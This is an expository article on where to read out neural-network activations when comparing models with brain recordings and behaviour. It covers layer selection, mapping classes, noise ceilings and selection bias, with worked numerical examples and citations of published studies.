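# Where to read out a neural network when comparing it with brains and behaviour, and whether the read-out is part of the model

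## From stimulus to score: what is read out of a network

Neuroscientists and psychologists use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They present the same images, sounds or sentences to a network and to people or animals, and measure how well the numbers inside the network predict brain recordings or behaviour. Most of this work concerns vision, where networks trained only to recognise objects predicted responses in the visual cortex better than models designed by hand. Public platforms such as Brain-Score now rate networks against collections of such data.

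To compare a network with brains or behaviour, researchers must decide which numbers to take from the network and how to turn them into a predicted measurement. This step, the read-out, gets less notice than the network or the data. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, list it among the field's open problems. They ask "where should we read from", what the read-out should be, and whether an ad hoc read-out is "considered part of the brain model or not". Their paper reproduces a talk from 2022, and they still regard the questions as open.

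### The two sides of the comparison

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers called a vector, which the next layer takes as its input. A deep network therefore holds many different descriptions of one photograph, one in each layer. In a language model, each layer holds one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher must choose a token as well as a layer.

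Networks are compared with several kinds of brain and behavioural data. Electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a lecture on a benchmarking toolkit, describes a data set with 1,024 recorded units in each of two macaques and 22,248 photographs. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, which are 1.8 millimetres across in one widely used data set. Each voxel combines signals from a great many neurons. Behavioural data include choices between alternatives, judgements of which pictures are alike, and how many milliseconds a reader spends on a word.

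Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, writes the problem as two tables, X for the network and Y for the brain. The rows of both are the same stimuli, but the columns are units in X and neurons or voxels in Y. Because the columns differ in number and kind, one table cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Nothing in the network's design specifies which unit should correspond to a given neuron. Researchers can also read every unit of the network but only a small fraction of the brain.

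In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) conclude that modelling neural data almost always requires some fitting. They give further reasons for this, which would apply even if the columns matched in number. A theory may predict that a neuron fires more for faces, but not by how much. An experimenter cannot tell from anatomy which neurons in a particular person will respond to faces. The measurement itself is noisy and often indirect.

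### The chain in symbols

Call the stimulus x, and write f_l(x) for the vector of activations at layer l. The read-out is a function g that turns this vector into a prediction, which the researcher then scores against the recorded response y:

x → f_l(x) → g(f_l(x)) → score against y

The function g comes out of a mapping class G, the set of functions that the researcher has agreed to consider. If G contains all weighted sums, which is the usual choice, the prediction for neuron j is

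ŷ_j = w_j1·a_1 + w_j2·a_2 + … + w_jN·a_N + b_j

Here a_1 to a_N are the N activations in f_l(x), and the weights w and the constant b_j are fitted separately to the responses of each neuron or voxel. A stricter class might allow only one-to-one matches, with at most one nonzero weight per neuron.

Ivanova and colleagues call f a model of brain function and g a mapping model. f is meant to mimic what neurons compute and is not trained on neural data, while g has free parameters fitted to neural data. The distinction is less clear when researchers fine-tune the network itself on recordings. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give a linear g a physical interpretation, in which it can represent how an electrode array samples some neurons and a voxel averages over many.

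*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compares 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second video clips. It shows which steps from stimulus to score come first and which depend on the data.

| Link in the chain | What Höfling and colleagues used | When its value becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Network f | 47 networks already trained on images or video | Before the brain data come in |
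| Candidate layers | Up to 15 per network, each compressed to 5,919 numbers | Before the brain data come in |
| Class G | Weighted sums, with a penalty on large weights | Before the brain data come in |
| Mapping g | Weights for each voxel, with one of 19 penalty strengths | During fitting, on 1,000 training clips |
| Layer l | The best layer for each brain region, averaged over people | During selection, on the training clips |
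| Score | Share of response variance predicted | Rule fixed beforehand; result from 102 other clips |

The layer is hard to classify in this table because it looks like a property of the network but was chosen using the brain data. Choosing the best of 15 layers is a mild form of fitting, so it needs the same safeguard as fitting the weights.

### Held-out data and the noise ceiling

That safeguard is testing on data that were not used in the fit. With 5,919 activations and 1,000 training clips, each voxel has more weights than examples. Without a penalty, the weighted sum could overfit, reproducing the training responses almost perfectly, including their noise, even if the activations had nothing to do with the brain. Cross-validation guards against this when data are scarce. The researcher divides the stimuli into, say, five parts, fits the mapping on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats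 until each part has been the test set once.

What a test shows also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a linear classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using responses in the retina. Tested on fresh recordings of the same photographs, it may do well because the particular images evoke distinct patterns. Testing whether the retina separates the two categories in a form that a weighted sum can use requires photographs of different cats and dogs. Similarly, a claim that a network predicts responses to natural images in general must be tested on natural images that were not used to fit the mapping.

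Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the standard formula, in which the highest correlation any model can reach is the square root of the share of response variance that the stimulus accounts for. For example, if that share is 0.5625 for a neuron, its ceiling is √0.5625 = 0.75. If a network with its read-out predicts the neuron's held-out responses with a raw correlation of 0.45, the normalised score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

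Experimenters have to estimate the share. In the split-half method, they average the responses to one half of the repeated showings of each stimulus, do the same for the other half, and correlate the two sets of averages across stimuli. If that correlation is r, the ceiling is √(2r / (1 + r)). The formula corrects for each half containing only half the data. A split-half correlation of about 0.39 gives the ceiling of 0.75.

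The resulting figure depends on conventions that readers easily overlook. In the worked example that Brain-Score publishes with its software, a raw value of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 yield a score of 0.076, the square of their ratio. By that convention, the invented neuron's 0.60 becomes 0.36. A common error raises the score instead. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns that split-half reliability gives the maximum variance a model can explain, and that many researchers mistake it for the maximum correlation. The preprint's literature survey suggests that this mistaken reading is the most common one. For the invented neuron, it would mean dividing 0.45 by 0.5625 and reporting 0.80.

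A correctly calculated ceiling can still be too low. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show mathematically and in simulations that the common estimators underestimate the ceiling when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal differently. Changes between one person's sessions can have the same effect. They recommend reporting an interval in such cases, from the raw score to the normalised one, because a ceiling that is too low inflates the normalised score. For the invented neuron, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.60, which is wide enough to cover many of the differences between competing networks.

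### Encoding, decoding and zero-shot comparison

A network layer with a fitted mapping that predicts neural responses to new stimuli is an encoding model. A decoder instead uses neural activity to predict something else, such as the label of a picture or the choice a person made. The simplest kind classifies a picture as "cat" or "dog" by comparing a weighted sum of voxel responses with a threshold. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that successful decoding shows that a region carries certain information in a usable format, but reveals little about how the brain computed it, because the decoder works backwards from response to stimulus. They make an exception for decoders that predict behaviour, because these work in the same direction as the brain's processing.

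A network also needs a decoder. To get a choice from it, a researcher has to reduce its activations to a single number, the decision variable, and apply a rule that turns that number into an answer. Vila-Tomás and colleagues worry about this step because a sophisticated decoder, rather than the network, could be responsible for human-like behaviour.

Some comparisons don't fit a mapping. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran both a zero-shot comparison and a fitted one on the choices of people who looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. In the zero-shot version, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for each pair of pictures (a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) and counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice. Guessing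 would agree with people a third of the time, and the best achievable agreement is about 67 per cent because people disagree among themselves.

For the fitted version, they learned a linear transformation of the activations from the human choices and tested it on pictures not used to learn it. Agreement rose substantially, and the same transformation also improved the match with two other sets of human similarity judgements. This transfer makes it less likely that the fit merely captured quirks of one experiment, but it does not show whether the human-like structure was already in the network or came from the transformation.

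Zero-shot comparisons still involve choices. For networks trained with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried two of the last layers and reported whichever agreed better with people. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the most common comparison of this kind for neural data, describes a system by how far apart it places every pair of stimuli. Höfling and colleagues used 102 test clips, which make 5,151 pairs, so they had one list of 5,151 distances for a network layer and another for a brain region. The score is the correlation between the two lists. The layer and the region can have different numbers of units, and no weights need fitting, but researchers still use the brain data to choose the layer.

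Fitting usually raises the score. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) notes that networks with fitted linear weights often predict brain and behavioural data more accurately than any other computational model. Accurate prediction may be enough for a brain–computer interface, but basic research usually also assumes that the better predictor is the better account of the mechanism. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, Alex Williams cautions against conflating prediction with mechanism, because one system may contain all the information needed to predict another while organising it quite differently.

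### How the same network can win and lose

A small example with invented numbers shows how much these choices can affect a comparison. One neuron responds to four images, and we compare two networks, A and B, as models of it. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, we assume that there is no noise and that the pattern holds for all further images. The last column gives each unit's correlation with the neuron.

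| Source of the numbers | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Correlation with neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (spikes) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Network A, layer 2, first unit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Network A, layer 2, second unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Network A, layer 5, first unit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Network A, layer 5, second unit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Network B, only unit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

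Suppose the researcher reads network A at layer 2 and allows any weighted sum. The second unit doesn't help there, so A scores 0.71, below B's 0.82. At layer 5 the two units add up to exactly 4, 2, 2, 0, so A scores 1.00 and ranks above B, though neither network has changed. If the researcher stays at layer 5 but allows only one-to-one matches, because they think a model's individual units should resemble individual neurons, A drops back to 0.71 and B ranks higher again.

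Real comparisons produce similar disagreements. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) used several popular measures to compare task-trained networks with two sets of neural recordings from monkeys. The measures differed on which networks were closer to the data, and even on whether a network did better than baselines made by modifying the neural data.

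The choice of layer can affect how well a language model appears to predict human reading. Earlier studies found that larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones. They used surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model makes each word given the words before it, and took it from the final layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) takes surprisal from internal layers instead, finds that these fit human data as well or better, and concludes that the field had underestimated the larger models. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis picked the best layer separately for each data set and measure and evaluated the fit on the same data, so part of the gain may come from having many layers to choose from.

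## Choosing which layer to read

Vision networks, like language models, offer many layers to choose from. *Feature representations useful for predicting image memorability* (2023) compares 16,860 layers from 64 networks, an average of more than 260 per network, with recordings from the visual cortex. Such comparisons often use only four brain regions: V1, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, then V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). These regions belong to the ventral stream, the series of areas that supports object recognition.

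Researchers match a network's many layers to a smaller number of brain areas in four ways. They build the match into the network, report whichever layer scores best, choose the layer on separate data, or let the fitting procedure combine all the layers. Because networks differ in depth, the choice of method can change their ranking as well as their scores.

### Building the match into the network

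Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, designed a network called CORnet-S so that researchers would not have to search for the right layer. It has four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear classifier that turns the last block's output into object categories. Signals pass through the same circuit twice in the V2 and IT blocks and four times in the V4 block, to imitate the recurrent connections in the cortex. A researcher with V4 recordings reads out the V4 block. The designers made this layer commitment before any comparison with data.

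Their reason was that newer networks had become hard to map onto anatomy. Researchers could easily assign the layers of early networks to areas of the ventral stream, but had no obvious way to do so for branching designs or for ResNet, a family of networks with up to several hundred layers. Kubilius and colleagues argue that a model should ideally supply its own mapping and leave no free parameter, although they call their division into four clearly separate regions simplistic.

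The CORnet-S team read their own model at its designated areas and every rival network at its most predictive layer. This favoured the rivals, but CORnet-S still had the highest overall Brain-Score, 0.471. However, committing to layers early does not remove selection. The team tried hundreds of architectures before arriving at this type of circuit, and they kept the stage of training with the highest Brain-Score, although ImageNet accuracy rose further a few epochs later. They left CORnet-S out of their checks with new monkeys and new images, so those checks cannot show how much of its lead came from the search.

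### Reporting the best layer

Kubilius and colleagues applied the second procedure to the rival networks. The researcher extracts activations from every candidate layer, fits a separate mapping for each, scores each mapping on held-out stimuli and reports the highest score. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024) uses the same rule to pick the best layer of each language model.

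Testing on held-out stimuli keeps overfitted weights from inflating a layer's score, but the chosen layer's score still tends to be too high if the researcher chose that layer by comparing the same held-out scores. Each measured score is the layer's true score plus an error that depends on the particular images, neurons and noise in the sample. The layer with the highest score tends to be one whose error was positive.

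To estimate this selection bias in a simple case, suppose one network has 5 layers and another has 20, every layer has a true score of 0.40, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 5 such errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 20 is 1.87 above. The expected best score is therefore 0.40 + 1.16 × 0.02 = 0.423 for the 5-layer network and 0.40 + 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.437 for the 20-layer one. Each of the 25 layers is equally likely to have the top score, so the deeper network has the higher best score 80% of the time.

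In practice the errors of different layers are correlated, because the researcher tests all the layers on the same images and neurons, and neighbouring layers compute similar things. If the errors of every pair of layers correlate at 0.9, the expected gain is only about 0.32 times (√(1 − 0.9)) what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Procedure | Expected score, 5 layers | Expected score, 20 layers | Gap |
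|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer, independent errors | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.014 |
| Best layer, errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.412 | 0.004 |
| Layer chosen on separate data | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

Correlation reduces the deeper network's margin more than its chance of coming out ahead. If the two networks also share the common part of the error, that part cancels in the comparison, and the deeper network still comes out ahead 80 per cent of the time. A ranking can therefore be unreliable even where the inflation looks negligible.

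Real layers differ in their true scores, which usually reduces the bias from picking the highest-scoring layer. If one layer's true score exceeds all the others by several times the measurement error, researchers will almost always pick that layer, and its measured score will be almost unbiased. The bias is worst when many layers have about the same true score.

Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the score more when researchers choose a layer for each voxel than when they choose one for a whole region, because a single voxel's score is much noisier than a region's average. With 20 layers and an error of 0.10 per voxel, choosing separately for each voxel adds about 0.19 to the average score. Choosing one layer for a region whose average has an error of 0.02 adds only 0.04.

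### Choosing on one data set and scoring on another

A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the two networks in the example both have an expected score of 0.40. When a network's layers have different true scores, the expected score is slightly below that of the best layer, because noise in the first set sometimes leads the researcher to choose a worse one. With two layers whose true scores are 0.40 and 0.38 and independent errors of 0.02, the researcher picks the worse one about 24 per cent of the time, and the expected score is 0.395. The method does not favour a network merely for having more layers.

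Brain-Score's rules include this procedure. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, distinguish a base model, such as a computer vision network, from a brain model, which adds commitments about how the network relates to a brain. These include which layers correspond to which regions, how many degrees of the visual field the input covers, and how activations scale to firing rates. Without them, they argue, a network makes no definite prediction that an experiment could refute. They accept that this requirement makes newly published networks slower to test.

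According to Brain-Score's *Developer Clarifications*, each model has a region-to-layer map, a table that lists one layer for each brain region. Whoever prepares the model picks the layer that scores best for each region on the public version of a benchmark, and the map stays the same when the platform scores the model on private data. Anyone can run a limited set of public benchmarks on their own computer, but Brain-Score runs the full set only for models submitted to its website. If a model has a map, Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision* attaches it to each score as a comment, so readers can check which layers produced the result.

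Other software then reuses this choice of layer. BERG's *brainscore_vision*, a tool that simulates neural recordings, reads each network at the layer its submitter specified. For V1 and V2, it fits the mapping to the responses of 102 and 103 neurons to synthetic textures. For V4 and IT, it uses responses from 88 and 168 recording sites to grey-scale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The layer that best suits textures may not best suit pictures of objects, so the tool's match between layers and brain areas is not necessarily a general fact about the network.

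Private data protect the result only while nobody uses them for selection. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes an entry to a Brain-Score competition. Its makers tried every layer on the public benchmarks and settled on the best ones before submitting. They reached their highest score on their fourth submission, whereas the winner had made nearly 60. If all submissions were equally good, with a true score of 0.40 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected best of 4 would be 0.421 and the expected best of 60 would be 0.446. Schrimpf and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed limiting how often a submitter can get test scores, for example to once a week, and continually adding new benchmarks.

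The second data set also has to be independent of the first, which is not easy to arrange in fMRI. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) modelled the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area on each side of the brain. These regions respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. Four people saw 185 images at least 20 times each. The researchers screened every layer of 60 models with ridge regression, a linear mapping that penalises large weights, and picked a version of ResNet-50 because it predicted the six regions best overall. They chose the layer for the left face area using data from the right face area, and vice versa. They then fixed the network and layers and fitted the final mapping.

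The two face areas belong to the same people, who saw the same images at the same moments, so a lapse of attention would affect both. Ratan Murty and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise between the hemispheres might slightly inflate the accuracy of their models. So when they compared the models with human raters, they predicted the responses of participants whose data were not used to build the model. The average correlation was 0.82, against 0.64 for the ratings of untrained volunteers, a gap far too large to come from a favourable choice of layer. They also say that they were looking for a good set of features, not trying to decide which network is the most brain-like. The precautions matter more when a study ranks networks, because the differences between good networks are often small.

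### Letting the fit weight every layer

Researchers can also leave the choice to the regression. Yang, Gee and Shi (2023), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, developed a method called FactorTopy for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Such networks often have one further token, the class token, which summarises the whole image. For every voxel i, FactorTopy learns a position in the image, a weight ω_il for each layer l, and a number α_i between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the class token and the patch tokens. The layer weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The features for the voxel are

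v_i = Σ_l ω_il · [(1 − α_i) · p_il + α_i · c_l]

Here p_il is the vector at the voxel's preferred position in layer l, and c_l is that layer's class token. A weighted sum of v_i then gives the predicted response. Unit 7 in one layer does not correspond to unit 7 in the next, so before averaging, the method applies a learned transformation to each layer that brings the units into a common order. It also requires neighbouring voxels to have similar layer weights, positions and values of α, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise in any one voxel.

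Yang and colleagues report how sharply each voxel prefers a layer. Their confidence measure is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the layer weights to the largest possible entropy, which is log L for L layers. It is 1 if all of a voxel's weight is on one layer and 0 if the weight is spread evenly across all layers. If the weight is split equally between two of 12 layers, the confidence is 1 − log 2 / log 12, or about 0.72. This value is the same whether the two layers are neighbours or at opposite ends of the network, so a reader also needs the weights to tell these cases apart.

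The researchers fitted these quantities on data from three people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. They divided 27,750 trials into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1 and kept all repeats of a picture in the same set. The test score avoids the selection bias described above because the test trials do not influence the weights. But the score is now for a blend rather than a single layer. The blend may combine early and late stages of the network, together with the transformations that align them, and the mapping class is larger. This is little problem for someone who wants the most accurate prediction, but it makes the blend less useful for testing whether a particular stage of the network works like V4, since a voxel's prediction may draw on stages that have no counterpart near V4 in the brain.

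### When the best layer is an unlikely one

Choosing the layer on separate data corrects for luck, but a layer can still score well for a reason that has little to do with the brain region. For example, Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared learning rules in a small network with three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and two fully connected layers. He trained copies of the network with backpropagation, the standard method, and with three alternatives meant to be more biologically plausible, and left further copies untrained. He then used RSA to compare them with the fMRI responses of three people to 720 images. He used a fixed mapping, in which the first convolutional layer stood for V1 and V2, the third for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that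 responds to objects, and the first fully connected layer for IT.

He also calculated the scores for every combination of layer and region. The results for V1 were as follows.

| Training | First convolutional layer | Best layer | Which layer was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 0.102 | First fully connected |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 0.027 | 0.027 | Second convolutional |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 0.022 | First convolutional |
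| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 0.015 | First fully connected |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 0.020 | First fully connected |

In the untrained network, a late layer matched V1 best, even though that layer combines information from the whole image and each V1 neuron responds to only a small part of it. Leutenegger suspects that this layer compresses the image into 512 numbers that happen to correlate with the fMRI signal. He concludes that best-layer analysis can mislead when layers differ in their number of units, and he defends fixed mappings based on anatomy. The choice of mapping also changes how the learning rules rank. One of his main findings was that feedback alignment had the lowest score at V1 under the fixed mapping, but under best-layer analysis it scores slightly above predictive coding.

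The jump from 0.053 to 0.102 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval around the lower figure runs from 0.039 to 0.069, and with only five layers, there are few chances for one to score high by luck. A researcher who chose the layer on half the images and scored it on the other half would probably pick the same late layer. The jump could instead come from a simple image property. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that luminance, a single number per image, scores 0.054 against the same V1 data. That is about as much as the untrained network's first layer scores, so the standard for a model to pass is evidently low here.

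There is nevertheless a good case for using the data to choose the layer. The design of most networks doesn't determine which layer should stand for V2, so a fixed mapping is the researcher's guess, and a poor guess lowers the network's score even though another layer would fit better. In Leutenegger's results, the network trained by backpropagation scored above the one trained by feedback alignment when the first convolutional layer stood for V2, but below it when the second did. For LOC, backpropagation scored 0.012 at the first fully connected layer and 0.008 at the layer he had assigned. Yang and colleagues found that the last layers of networks trained on ImageNet labels or on image segmentation best fitted regions in the middle of the visual hierarchy, so assigning the last layer to the highest region by analogy with the brain would have been the wrong choice for those networks.

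A fixed mapping stops researchers from matching a late layer to V1 because of a coarse correlation, while data-driven selection keeps a good network from scoring badly because a researcher assumed the wrong layer. Researchers who score all the layers on the selection data could publish every score without further analysis, so that readers could see whether the chosen layer stands out or many others do about as well. These scores alone can't show whether the best-fitting layer corresponds to its region in any deeper sense.

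### What "a layer" leaves open

Researchers who name the same layer may still read different numbers from it. Leutenegger uses "first convolutional layer" for the output of a block made up of a convolution, a normalisation step, a nonlinear rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each square of four positions. Reading before or after the nonlinear rule can change how well a unit matches a neuron. If a unit produces −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four images before the rule, it produces 0, 0, 1 and 2 after it. A neuron that fires 0, 0, 1 and 2 spikes for those images correlates perfectly with the values after the rule and at 0.95 with the values before it.

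Another choice is how to pool over positions. In the learning-rule comparison, Leutenegger averaged each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards all information about where things are. This leaves 32 numbers for the first layer, compared with 512 for the fully connected layer that scored higher. A follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), replaced RSA with ridge regression and kept a separate average for each cell of a grid. The trained network's median correlation with V1 voxels was 0.064 with a single cell (32 features) and 0.088 with an eight-by-eight grid (2,048 features). The trained network was ahead of the untrained one at every grid size, and its lead grew from 0.021 to 0.045 as the grid became finer.

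However, adding features does not always improve the score. Leutenegger added the trained network's features on a four-by-four grid to a simple set describing luminance and contrast. The combination scored 0.090, lower than the 0.106 for the simple set alone. He suggests that the two groups of features may need separate penalties.

Researchers often compress large layers to make them manageable. Kubilius and colleagues reduced each layer to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from image to image, before fitting. A layer with 800 units loses nothing, but one with 100,000 units keeps only its 1,000 strongest patterns of variation, and a neuron may depend on a weaker one. The memorability study left out very small layers, those with fewer than 24 units.

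Comparisons that fit no weights are sensitive to whether researchers centre the units, that is, subtract each unit's average over all the images. Suppose three units average 10, 1.5 and 1.5. One image evokes the responses (10, 1, 2) and another evokes (10, 2, 1). These patterns correlate at 0.98, mainly because the first unit responds strongly to both images. After centring, they become (0, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, −0.5), which correlate at −1. RSA with correlation distances would therefore treat the images as nearly identical without centring and as different as possible with it.

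This detail was enough to overturn the main result of the learning-rule comparison. The untrained network's lead over backpropagation at V1 was +0.030 with raw units and −0.011 when Leutenegger standardised them by centring each unit and dividing it by its standard deviation. In his follow-up, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 of 28 distinct combinations of normalisation and distance measure and clearly behind in 9. The other 14 were inconclusive. He has since added a note to the original paper saying that its central result is not robust. He has not repeated the best-layer analysis with standardised units, so the figure of 0.102 may also depend on this convention.

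The size of the input image also matters, because the same filter covers a smaller part of the scene when the image has more pixels. Leutenegger trained his networks on images 32 pixels wide and tested them at 224. When he tested them at 32, the difference at V1 between the network trained with backpropagation and the untrained network almost disappeared, with scores of 0.046 and 0.045. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels matched V1 best at a lower resolution, which suggests that testing at the training resolution isn't always the right choice.

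Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) describe most of these decisions in detail in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*. They asked whether units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks respond to photographs in the same way as the corresponding brain regions. In convolutional networks, their candidate layers were the convolutions, the normalisation and nonlinear stages, and the final pooling layer. In transformers, they read each block at four points: after the first normalisation, after self-attention (the step in which tokens exchange information), after the second normalisation, and after the small network that processes each token separately. A transformer block adds the result of self-attention, and later that of the small network, to a running total. They read both results before the addition, so they obtained only what each step contributed. A transformer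 with 12 blocks has 48 candidate layers. They excluded the final classification layers.

They also treated every token separately to preserve spatial information. A transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel squares has 196 patch tokens. If each token is a vector of 768 numbers, one stage has more than 150,000 units, compared with 768 for the class token alone.

They kept only the selective units among these. A unit counted as face-selective if its response to faces exceeded its response to each of the other categories by a strict statistical threshold (t > 7) in a standard set of test pictures, which experimenters had also used to locate the regions in the human participants. For each candidate layer, they averaged the responses of the face-selective units and correlated this average, correcting for noise, with the fusiform face area's average response to 485 photographs in four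 people. The layer with the highest median correlation represented the network for that region. They repeated the procedure for bodies and scenes, so a different layer could represent the network for each category.

The reported scores came from 515 other photographs, which all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen three times. The four people who supplied the selection data were among the eight, so the test used new images but not entirely new participants. Any advantage from this overlap would have helped the networks, but they still fell well short of the agreement between people. After correction for noise, the average responses of the face, body and scene regions correlated between people at 0.98 or above. The best network scored 0.32 lower for faces, 0.25 lower for bodies and 0.31 lower for scenes. The researchers had searched every stage for the closest match, so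 a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of units within the layer mattered more. Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted a mapping from all the units of a layer to predict the brain regions. Removing the category-selective units hardly changed its accuracy, but using only those units lowered it substantially.

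## When a layer can be said to match a brain region

Each of these procedures finds the layer that best predicts a region. Researchers often then say that the layer "corresponds" to the region, which can mean three different things.

The weakest claim that a layer matches a region is about shared variance. It means only that the layer's activations predict the region's responses better than any other layer's do. A claim about order adds that the layer and the region sit at the same stage of processing, so if V1 comes before V4 in the brain, the layer matched to V1 also comes before the layer matched to V4 in the network. A claim about substitution is that the layer and the region do the same job, so the region's activity could replace the layer's activations and the rest of the network would still work.

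A layer can share variance with a brain region without meeting the order or substitution criteria, as in this invented example. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and everything after a certain late layer depends only on the sign of that layer's second unit. We compare this layer with a brain region early in the visual pathway that responds only to contrast.

| Image | Layer, first unit | Layer, second unit | Brain region (spikes) |
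|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, high contrast | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Dog, high contrast | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Cat, low contrast | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, low contrast | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Adding 3 to the first unit gives the region's response exactly, so the layer scores 1.00. No other layer can score higher, even though this layer is late and the region is early. To test whether the region's activity can replace the layer's, we fit a mapping from the region to the layer. It reproduces the first unit perfectly, but the region carries no information about the animal, so the best prediction for the second unit is its average, zero, for every image. The mapped activity captures 90 per cent of the layer's variance, but the network performs at chance when this activity replaces the layer's.

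In real networks, too, the layers that best predict brain regions can be in a different order from the regions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), the final layer of SAM, a network that outlines objects in pictures, aligned with the early visual cortex, while the final layer of another network, MAE, aligned with high-level areas.

### The early-to-early, late-to-late pattern

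The claim that network layers match visual areas in order goes back to 2014, when Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted responses across the macaque visual cortex, with the higher layers matching IT. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reviews the work that followed. Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) compared human fMRI with AlexNet, an eight-layer network, and matched its lower layers to V1, V2 and V3 and its deeper layers to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex. Eickenberg and colleagues (2017) also found that different layers predicted different visual areas. Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain and the networks build complex features in the same sequence.

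The pattern has held up in newer data. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) ranks each network's layers by how well they predict early, middle and high-level areas, and finds strong agreement between two independent fMRI data sets. However, the pattern depends on comparing the brain with the network's activations. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) also compares the brain with gradients, the error signals that travel backwards through a network during training. For gradients, the order tends to reverse, and early visual areas align best with those of deep layers.

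Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, reduced the pattern to one number. They used fMRI data from three people who viewed 1,250 photographs, and numbered five regions in order as V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined higher visual cortex (HVC). For each of up to 1,000 units per layer, they trained linear decoders to predict the unit's activation from each region, and recorded which region predicted it best. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation, across units, between layer number and best region number. They calculated a second correlation by finding the best layer for each voxel, and averaged the two to get the score. Because networks differ in depth, they always used five layers: the first, the last and three chosen at random, averaging over 10,000 random choices.

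For example, if one unit from each of five layers has V1, V1, V2, V4 and HVC as its best region, in layer order, the rank correlation is 0.97. If the best regions move back and forth (V1, V3, V1, V3, HVC), it is 0.74. Scores for real networks are lower because units within a layer also differ from one another.

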